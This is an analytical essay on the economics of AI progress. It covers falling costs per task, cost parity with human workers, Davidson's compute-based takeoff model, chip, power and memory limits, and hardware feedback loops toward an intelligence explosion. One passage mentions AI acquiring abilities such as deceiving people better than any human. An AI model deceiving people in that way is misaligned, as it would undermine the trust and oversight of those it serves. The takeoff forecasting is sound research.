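In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) accounted for the longer answers by calculating the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark. They multiplied archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used, then looked at the best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For a fixed score, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a test of competition mathematics. The estimate for a programming benchmark was a 4.7-fold fall a year, but it was based on only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs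 from a price rise of about half to a 32-fold fall.

Gundlach and colleagues sum up their results as a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, somewhat slower than Epoch's 13-fold. The two studies cover different periods and use partly different tests, but they are not independent, because both draw on Epoch's benchmark results. For a system that starts at 100 times the human cost, the disagreement moves the date of cost parity with humans by only about a year.

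How new the ability is makes a larger difference. According to Pplware, the cost of a given score fell by an average of 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) just after a model first reached it, but by only 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the price of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest band only 1.7-fold.

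If an AI's price falls quickly at first and then more slowly, it can close a small cost gap with humans sooner than a steady decline would, but take longer to close a large one. For example, if the quarterly price drop shrinks evenly from 66% to 32% over two years and then stays there, an AI that starts at 100 times the human cost reaches parity in about a year and a half, a little sooner than the table gives for a steady 13-fold fall. An AI that starts at 10,000 times the human cost takes more than four years, compared with 3.6 in the table.

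### Price per token and price per finished task

AI companies charge by the token, but a customer wants a finished piece of work:

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt × attempts per success

The price per token and the cost per task can move in opposite directions. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. Epoch AI calculates that the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in those eight months. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, so the price per token must have roughly tripled.

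The cost of a success also depends on the number of attempts. If a model costs $1 an attempt and succeeds one time in ten, each success costs $10 on average, excluding the cost of checking the failures. OpenAI tells business customers that an expensive model that gets the answer right first time may be the cheapest once they count retries, review and rework. OpenAI has an interest in saying this because it sells expensive models, but the arithmetic is correct. A comparison between an AI and a professional should also include the costs of retries, review and rework.

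Token prices have fallen far more slowly than 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of model capability estimated from thousands of benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), a factor of 1.7. Other reasonable ways of building the capability scale give central estimates from about 29% to 59%. The price index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. At a yearly factor of 1.7, a system that starts at 100 times the human cost would take about nine years to match it.

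Zhu's index covers the whole market, whereas Epoch follows a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. That doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because the lowest token price among the more capable models in Zhu's data also fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the capability required. Using fewer tokens may explain much of the rest, as may the different dates and tests.

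Zhu tried to settle this by estimating the price per completed task, but the data were too poor to show whether it fell or rose. The token counts came from one round of measurements in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch had found to be cheapest at some level of performance. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version and says the data cannot be used to test Epoch's estimate. Studies that count tokens are the better guide for the parity calculation, because AI competes with professionals on finished work.

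### The case of o3

Solving visual puzzles with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was extremely expensive at first. Gundlach and colleagues report that in December 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of such puzzles. The figure comes from François Chollet, who created the benchmark. A person paid $100 an hour would take thirty hours to earn that much, and most people need only minutes to solve one of these puzzles.

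On another test, GPQA Diamond, o3 cost an average of $0.30 per question and got about 81% of them right, according to an Epoch estimate reported by Pplware. A scientist paid $100 an hour earns $0.30 in eleven seconds, so o3 cost less than a human on this test from the start. The earlier figure is about ten thousand times higher. It comes from a different test and a different version of the model, but the gap suggests how much the cost depends on the task and on how long the developer lets the model think. An AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks may also be far cheaper than people at some of them and far more expensive at others.

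Less than eighteen months later, according to the same account, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score on the science questions for $0.0004 a question. That is a 725-fold fall in cost, or about 80-fold a year, well above Epoch's average. The dates are doubtful, because Pplware gives o3's release as 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini. The full o3 came out in April, and counting from then would make the yearly rate higher.

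A single decision by OpenAI may account for part of the 725-fold fall. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), dated 30 July, announced an 80% cut in Luna's price. If Epoch used the new price, that cut accounts for a factor of five. OpenAI credited gains in efficiency, but it cut the price of Terra, the next model up, by only 20% on the same day. Customers can't tell from the prices whether OpenAI's engineers found far more waste in Luna or whether the company also wanted to compete harder at the cheap end of the market.

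### Whether new abilities arrive at a higher price

Since o1 and o3, developers have improved models partly through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at problems. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most of the benefit comes from teaching models to make good use of longer chains of reasoning. If he is right, the developer has to pay for the longer reasoning every time the model is used. The cost of training is spread across all the tasks customers bring, so a $1 billion training run adds only $1 to each of a billion tasks. But if each task needs $100 worth of reasoning, that cost per task stays the same however many customers there are.

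Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer reasoning. His main evidence, which Epoch AI sets out in its reply, is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics test, a hundred times more reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the second gain is roughly half the first, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take two hundredfold increases in training compute, or 10,000 times as much.

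Epoch AI doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. He found the later models o3 and GPT-5 broadly consistent with his estimate. But better training methods can make the slope much steeper. It more than doubled in one study that Epoch cites, though with far less compute than OpenAI uses. Developers had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a small part of their costs. They have probably improved it since, so it may now achieve more than the old charts show.

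The larger disagreement is about whether high running costs last. Epoch AI accepts that new abilities often need long reasoning and can be expensive at first, but it estimates that the cost of any given ability then falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In its example, the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. If the cost falls 10-fold a year, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Developers can cut costs by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teaching models to reason more briefly and making each token cheaper to produce. Ord had also examined the cost of the tasks in METR's test suite, but only for models that were the best available when they came out. Epoch AI points out that launch prices can't show how quickly the same ability becomes cheap afterwards.

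Ord's argument is mostly about the starting cost in the parity formula, while Epoch AI's reply is mostly about the yearly fall, so they could both be right. Gundlach and colleagues find evidence for both. The price of achieving a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. For instance, if tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as many, the best model costs ten times more to run. The estimate of rising costs is based on only a handful of record-setting models for each benchmark, so the rate of increase is very uncertain.

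Spending more also accounted for a larger share of the progress on some tests than on others. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost constant. On programming and competition mathematics, the difference was small, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved the models without making each answer longer. The small difference counts somewhat against Ord's view that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making answers longer.

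If the cost of running the best-performing AI kept rising fivefold a year, and the price of a fixed ability fell fivefold a year, each year that AGI took to arrive would add a year to the wait afterwards for it to become cheap. That is the worst case for cheap AGI, and it assumes that the cost of hiring people for the work stays the same. But that cost also rises as AI takes on longer tasks. If a week of an AI's work costs forty times as much as an hour of it, the AI is no more expensive relative to a person. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that even the initial price matters only relative to what people would charge, and Epoch AI repeats this point.

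### Chips, software and profit margins

A falling price doesn't always mean that AI needs less hardware, because companies can also accept a smaller profit. Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes by looking at open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run them. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, which should keep its price close to the cost of running it. How much faster other models' prices fell is therefore a rough measure of how much profit margins shrank. Gundlach and colleagues then divide the yearly rate at which open-weight prices fell by the yearly improvement in the chip performance a dollar buys, and attribute the rest to better software.

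| Yearly price fall for a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All best-value models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| due to shrinking margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| due to cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| due to better software | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The three causes multiply to give the total, apart from rounding. The software estimates for the two benchmarks are close, at around threefold a year, and most of the difference between the benchmarks comes from margins. But the 90% interval for software on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8, and the calculation no longer gives a clear fall on that benchmark if it includes all open-weight models instead of just the best-value ones.

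Evidence from training supports the threefold figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares it with an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The paper warns that developers can reduce the compute needed to run a model by using more in training, for example by training a small model for longer or on a larger model's answers. Cutting running compute tenfold in this way takes roughly 10 to 100 times more training compute. Gundlach and colleagues count such methods as software progress, so some of the apparent improvement in software may come from using more training compute.

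Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, slightly above the hardware figure in the table. Most of the gain came when buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Hardware prices also include profits. Epoch AI notes that most of the money goes to Nvidia, whose margins are relatively high.

The causes of falling prices have very different effects on takeoff speed. Suppose the first AGI is expensive and its developer keeps it for its own research. The developer pays the running cost and no margin, so competition between sellers won't let it run more copies. Cheaper chips help only when it buys new ones, while better software lets it run more copies on the chips it already has. If software improves threefold a year, those chips can run 100 times as many copies after about four years. Hardware improvements alone would take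 more than eleven years to cut the cost 100-fold. The 13-fold rate at which prices have fallen for customers is therefore probably too optimistic for a developer using its own AGI, unless software starts to improve faster than it has.

### Whether the first AGI would follow the trend

Prices may fall rapidly at first partly because of shrinking margins. The first company to reach a new level of ability can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* attributes this possible explanation to Emberson and Roodman, and notes that the cost of producing AI need not be falling as fast as its price. Emberson and Roodman did not test the explanation. If it is correct, the first AGI would cost its developer less to run than its launch price suggested, but that cost would also fall more slowly than the price. If no competitor could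 build an equivalent system, customers could face a high price for longer than they are used to.

The benchmarks are also a rather favourable sample of work, because their questions are short, computers can check the answers, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. Small models trained to imitate larger ones do particularly well on benchmarks but, as Epoch AI admits, seem more brittle elsewhere. A small imitation of an expensive AGI might therefore pass the same tests but fail at running a project. Epoch AI also suspects that a model needs some minimum number of parameters for strong general ability, however well its developer trains it. The cost of general ability might then fall quickly until models reach that minimum size and more slowly afterwards, as further savings would have to come from cheaper chips, shorter reasoning and more efficient ways of running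 the same model.

On the other hand, the cost could fall faster than before if an expensive AGI helped make itself cheaper, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, to make the family cheaper to run by finding calculations that the company's chips could do in advance, do in parallel or skip (quoted in Willison, 2026). An AGI might make more advanced improvements than these.

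## How spending, chips and software together set the pace

Better software, cheaper chips and bigger budgets each let developers train more capable AI. The first two also reduce the cost of running an AI that already exists. Davidson built his 2023 model of takeoff on all three. In his model, takeoff starts when AI can readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and ends when it can readily automate all of them.

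### The calculation

Davidson assumes that AI becomes more capable as developers put more effective compute into training it. For the largest training run in the world at a given time,

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson measures software against the algorithms of 2020. Effective compute rises twentyfold if software becomes twice as good, a dollar buys twice as many FLOP, and the developer spends five times as much.

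Takeoff time is then a distance divided by a speed:

takeoff time ≈ gap in effective compute / speed of crossing it

The gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much, but he finds anything from one to eight plausible. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, developers need eight years to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude.

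Nobody has measured the gap, and the evidence for its size is indirect. OpenAI used about 300 times more compute to train GPT-3 than GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which would make the gap about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller estimate. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher, so a brain ten times larger might score 120 points higher, which seems more than enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger needs perhaps 100 times more training compute, or two orders of magnitude. Davidson admits that this extrapolation is heroic. It also treats intelligence as a single scale, but AI is already far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so AI could automate many tasks long before it could do the rest.

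The gap would be more than five orders of magnitude if AI could learn a fifth of human work from ten-second examples but had to practise on month-long projects to learn the rest. However, firms find it hard to hand over part of a job, so an AI that they could easily use for 20% of the work might have to be nearly good enough to do all of it, which would narrow the gap.

### From eight years to three

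Davidson first estimated the speed from human investment alone, as if developers only ever used their AI for demonstrations. He expected investment to surge once the world "wakes up" to what AI is worth, and assumed these rates from then on:

- World spending on AI computing doubles about every three years.
- The share of the world's AI chips that the largest training run uses roughly triples each year, until it reaches a limit.
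- FLOP per dollar doubles about every three years, and later faster.
- Software doubles in quality about every 2.2 years.

Together these rates raise effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by about 0.4 once the share of chips can't rise further. (Davidson's growth rate for the share, 72% compounded continuously, is closer to doubling than tripling each year, and his total of 0.7 fits doubling.) In his main case the share can grow tenfold, which covers one of the four orders of magnitude. The other factors cover the remaining three at 0.4 a year, so takeoff takes about eight years.

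He then built a simulation of the whole economy, the Full Takeoff Model. In the model, extra bottlenecks on human investment lengthen takeoff from eight years to twelve. But AI also starts to do some of the research on software and chips, which shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, to five years.

Suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, so they do twice as much of it. If there are also far more AI workers than there were people, they do much more than the old amount of their own half, though the human half holds back the total. With Davidson's best guess about this bottleneck, automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies research by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% speeds research up 1.25-fold to twofold, automating 50% speeds it up twofold to eightfold, and automating 75% speeds it up fourfold to 64-fold. Most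 of the acceleration therefore comes near the end, as the median doubling times from his simulations show:

| Time before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | Software doubles in | FLOP per dollar doubles in | World output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

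Davidson warns that the growth in world output is too fast, because the model has no delay between developing an AI and using it.

Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. He threw out combinations that implied AI could already do much more than it could in 2023, which reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Accounting for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work cut the median takeoff to about three years. In the final results, the median is 2.9 years, the 10th percentile 0.8 years and the 90th percentile 12.5 years, though Davidson writes about 11 in the text. Counting only tasks in software and hardware research, the median is longer, at 4.3 years, because AI reaches 20% of those tasks earlier.

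### Why easier AGI means a faster takeoff

The compute needed to train AGI affects takeoff speed more than any other input. Davidson's median estimate is about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. When he lowered it to about 10³¹, the median takeoff time fell from 2.9 years to 1.7 (10th percentile 0.5, 90th percentile 6.1), and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

One reason is that the gap can't be as large if AGI takes less compute. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On Davidson's cautious assumption that software doubles in efficiency every two and a half years, software was four times better in 2025 than in 2020, so this run was worth 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If AGI needs 10³¹ FLOP with those algorithms, it is only 3.7 orders of magnitude beyond Grok 4, and the gap must be smaller than that if Grok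 4 couldn't readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. If AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap could be as large as 8.7 orders of magnitude.

The other reason is that a developer can buy or rent existing chips much faster than anyone can make new ones. If AGI is easy, takeoff begins while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's AI chips, and the developer can multiply that share within a year or two. If AGI is hard, developers will have raised the share as far as they can before takeoff begins, and after that training can grow only as fast as chips and software improve.

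The table works through an easy case and a hard one with Davidson's speeds.

| | Easy AGI | Hard AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for AGI, with 2020 algorithms | 10³¹ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP |
| Training compute for AI that can do 20% of tasks | 10²⁹ FLOP | 10³² FLOP |
| Gap | 2 orders of magnitude | 4 orders of magnitude |
| Room to raise the share of chips | Tenfold | None |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 0.7 orders of magnitude | 0.4 orders of magnitude |
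| Takeoff with no help from AI | 2.9 years | 10 years |
| Takeoff if AI's help makes it 2.5 times faster | 1.1 years | 4 years |

The gap in the hard case is twice as large but takes three and a half times as long to cross. Davidson's sets of simulations differ less because each covers a wide range of training requirements around its median.

This can be reconciled with Sandberg's argument that takeoff is sharper if AI arrives late, after hardware has become plentiful. Sandberg was concerned with what happens after the first human-level AI, while Davidson's main results end at about that point. If AGI is hard to develop, progress could be slow until human-level AI and fast afterwards.

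An example from Davidson, quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows why. A developer trains AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months, then uses a tenth of the same chips to run it. If each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the developer can run 100 million copies. If training had taken only 10²⁸ FLOP, it could run 10,000. Davidson accepts that if AGI needs less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train, there may not be enough copies to speed up research much. The number of copies rises with training compute in this example because he holds the compute needed to run each copy fixed. That assumption would be wrong if AGI were harder to train only because the model had to be bigger.

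In Davidson's best-guess case, developers could run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time they had trained the first. He doubts they would leave so much hardware unused until then, since extra thinking can make up for a weaker model. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimates that extra thinking could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and bring it about five years earlier. Developers would then be using part of the hardware overhang before AGI arrived, to get better work from weaker AI.

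### What has happened since 2023

Davidson guessed that the world would recognize AI's value around 2034. Astral Codex Ten soon called that guess "way too conservative". Investment has since grown faster than Davidson assumed it would even after that recognition.

| | Davidson's assumption | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | World spending on AI computing grows 26% a year | The largest cloud companies' capital spending grows about 70% a year |
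| New computing capacity | About 1.6-fold a year | About 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
| Software | About 1.4-fold a year | About 2.7-fold a year from 2012 to 2023 |

The spending figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In April 2026 Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the big cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion during the year, which at 70% growth implies about $400 billion in 2025. Some of this money pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems rather than chips. The capacity figure is also from Epoch AI, and measures the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. It grew about sixfold in 2023, during the first rush after ChatGPT, and its growth has slowed considerably since. The software figure is the estimate used in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and is the least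 certain of the three.

Training runs have grown faster still, because developers have also taken a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. There is little data on the newest models because their developers rarely publish such figures. Fivefold growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, as much as Davidson assumed for chips, spending and software combined. Adding software improvement of 2.7-fold a year would raise the growth in effective compute to about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, developers would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in three and a half years without any help from AI.

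The leading developers are rapidly increasing their spending on compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, Epoch AI reported that November. In 2023 it had spent $433 million. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The supply of new computing power is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the two companies can't keep this up for long without taking chips that would otherwise go to others.

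### How much room is left

The chips they could still take are a large part of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100:

| Developer | AI chips in use, in H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
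| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

The five developers together used about 6 million chips. The world had about 16 million in operation, or 12 million if new chips take six months to install instead of three, so the developers' share was about 40% to 50%. The remaining chips did work such as recommending social media posts, running smaller companies' models and generating video.

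An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity for 90 days, OpenAI's chips could have completed a run of roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the size of Grok 4's. All 16 million chips could have completed a run of roughly 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. A developer could therefore scale up training about tenfold by using all its chips for a single run, and another tenfold by taking over every other AI chip in the world.

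In 2023, Davidson estimated that there was room to scale up training runs by three to four orders of magnitude, and expected this to shrink to one or two by 2030. By the estimate used here, it had already shrunk to at most two by the end of 2025. The room is even smaller if a developer has finished a larger training run than Grok 4's without publishing how much compute it used.

AI companies would have to give up a lot to gain even the first order of magnitude. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, so cutting them all off would only double what it had for research and training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, so dropping them would increase its compute for other work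 by little more than a third. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Using it for one giant run would make that model better but delay the software research behind the next one.

Gaining the second order of magnitude takes time because other owners have to give up their chips. In a scenario from Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own compute each year while the world total triples. Their combined share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

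In Davidson's simulations, takeoff mostly took less than a year when either the gap was narrow and developers still had plenty of room to raise their share of the chips, or AI was already doing much of the AI research when takeoff began. The first case is becoming less likely because developers are using up that room early. Revenue gives a rough idea of how far off takeoff is. Davidson calculated that AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to world output to have automated 1% of cognitive tasks. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Revenue understates what AI is worth to customers, and AI could readily do more than firms have so far asked of it. But takeoff in Davidson's sense starts at 20% of tasks, which would be worth around $10 trillion a year, so it may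 still be some way off, and developers could have used most of the room by then.

Existing chips leave more room to run extra copies of a model than to train bigger ones. Epoch estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million digital workers, assuming it had 480,000 H100s. The 16 million in operation at the end of 2025 could run about 33 times as many workers, or 230 million, if their owners used them for nothing else. Owners might choose to do this, because a chip that can do an engineer's work will usually earn more than one that selects advertisements.

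### Money, power and memory

Once the leading developers have most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would have to more than double its investment every year to keep compute growing fourfold a year, even as chips improve. Total investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. After a few more doublings, only a much faster-growing economy could support it. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects more than $2 trillion in 2028, which would be rapid growth but well short of doubling every year. If investment stopped growing, the stock of chips would still increase for years, so AI progress would slow but not stop.

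Borrowing can let companies keep spending more than their operations bring in, for a time. The capital spending of five big technology companies was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, nearly seven times the cash it holds. Even so, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on the leading developers.

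Delivery times already limit AI developers. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but customer demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Epoch AI reports that hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. The three quantities in Davidson's formula therefore affect one another. When developers rush to buy more chips than factories can supply, prices rise and each dollar buys fewer FLOP.

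Electricity sets a more distant limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. A hundred times as much computing with today's chips would need thousands of gigawatts, roughly all the electricity the world now generates. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in two years while their computing power grew 17-fold, so its chips became only about 1.8 times as efficient. Unless efficiency improves much faster, software will have to provide most of any gain of several orders of magnitude.

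Memory matters most for running copies. It now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Counting FLOP alone would therefore underestimate how fast the possible number of copies is growing. In another analysis, from October 2026, Epoch estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of an efficient open one.

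If AGI is expensive to run at first, adding chips also shortens the time until a developer can run many copies. A developer whose software improves threefold a year needs about four years to run 100 times as many copies on the chips it already has. If its stock of chips also grows 2.5-fold a year, it needs 2.3 years, and if the stock grows fourfold, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, it needs less than two.

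### Better chips and more chips

AI could eventually speed up the supply of hardware as well as software progress. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops that would run through chips, in addition to the software loop.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Existing factories then make better chips, which run more and better AI, which designs even better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and operate the factories. More factories make more chips, and the AI that runs on those chips designs better robots to build more factories.

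The loops differ greatly in how long one round takes. A round of software improvement takes about three months. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but replacing the world's chips takes much longer. Nvidia's AI revenue has been doubling about every year, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. A developer could get enough new chips for its largest training run sooner by taking a bigger share of them. Building a chip factory takes years.

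| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | About 50% | 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | 6 more |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | 5 more, and another 9 using solar power in space |

The probabilities are the judgements of Davidson and colleagues, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. A feedback loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because each doubling then takes less time than the one before. Doubling the research effort on computer hardware has historically produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, or a 32-fold improvement. That is far above the threshold for acceleration, but the figure would be lower if only the thinking doubled and the laboratory equipment didn't, and it should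 fall as chips approach physical limits. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate, provided that raw materials don't run short.

So the loops that Davidson and colleagues think most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. They expect AI to automate software research first, because AI companies have all the data on it and can test the results on a computer. Chip research would come later, because chip engineers often learn as apprentices outside the AI companies and have to test their ideas in the physical world. Chip production would come last, because it needs advanced robots. Chan and colleagues also focus on software for these reasons, but they cite a separate study, with Davidson as first author, which found that automating software and hardware research together fast enough could in principle cause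 an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

In his 2023 report, Davidson expected AI to take over a significant part of hardware research years before AGI, so that the world's computing power might already be rising very rapidly when AGI arrived. The order of automation in the 2025 paper makes this less likely. If AI companies automate their own research well before anyone automates chip design, the first AGI will run on roughly the hardware that ordinary investment has provided.

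The hardware loops matter most if the software loop turns out to be weak. Progress could then still accelerate, but over years and with many more organisations involved. Better chips would require the cooperation of companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and a large expansion of production would favour countries with a strong industrial base, such as China. The expansion would also be harder to hide from governments than software improvements, because they could see the factories being built.

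### What the model leaves out

The most basic of the many limitations Davidson lists is his premise that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, a gap measured in compute is a poor guide to how far away it is. He also leaves out training data and the simulated environments in which AI practises tasks. Takeoff would be slower than in his model if developers needed years to create these, and faster if they could produce them quickly.

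The model also leaves out the delay before firms put a new AI to work, and the delay before researchers whose tasks AI has taken over move on to something useful. Davidson expects such delays to matter less in AI research than elsewhere, because developers use their own systems without having to satisfy regulators or nervous customers. He also calls his assumptions about how investors respond to AI "hacky".

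The model also assumes that AI improves smoothly as inputs grow, though Davidson sees about a 6% chance of a jump around human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. The model can't predict when AI will acquire particular dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people better than any human can. Those abilities may matter more than the share of cognitive tasks AI can do.

Games provide some evidence against a takeoff of only a few years. In chess, Go and checkers, AI took decades to go from human beginner to champion level. Davidson replies that investment in these programs grew slowly and that AI did none of the research. He adds that only the range among professional players matters for automating jobs, and that this range is much narrower than the one from beginner to champion. These are good reasons to expect faster progress in the economy, though they don't show how much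 faster.

Davidson adjusted his results by hand to allow for all this. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, mainly because of possible jumps, and made takeoff about 30% longer in general because of delays. His median stayed at three years, but the range widened. He gives a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than about four months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than twenty years.

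Astral Codex Ten changed the inputs in the online version of the model. It was easy to shift the date of AGI, but much harder to prevent some kind of explosion in software progress. The explosion disappeared if adding more researchers hardly helped, if the tasks AI couldn't do held everything else back, or if all the inputs were set to their conservative values at once. So the model gives stronger reason to expect AI progress to accelerate than to expect the acceleration in any particular year.

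Davidson has since concentrated on what happens once AI does the research. In March 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, he estimated that this would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. The estimate doesn't replace his three-year median for takeoff, which concerns a different question. At the recent pace of about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, three years of progress is 3.3 orders of magnitude, which is also the median gap in his simulations between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AGI. A developer could therefore go from one to the other in a single year of such compressed progress.

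## Whether AI research done by AI could speed itself up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026) starts from this passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute that an explosion is certain. A better AI can do more research, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, and progress accelerates only if the first effect is stronger.

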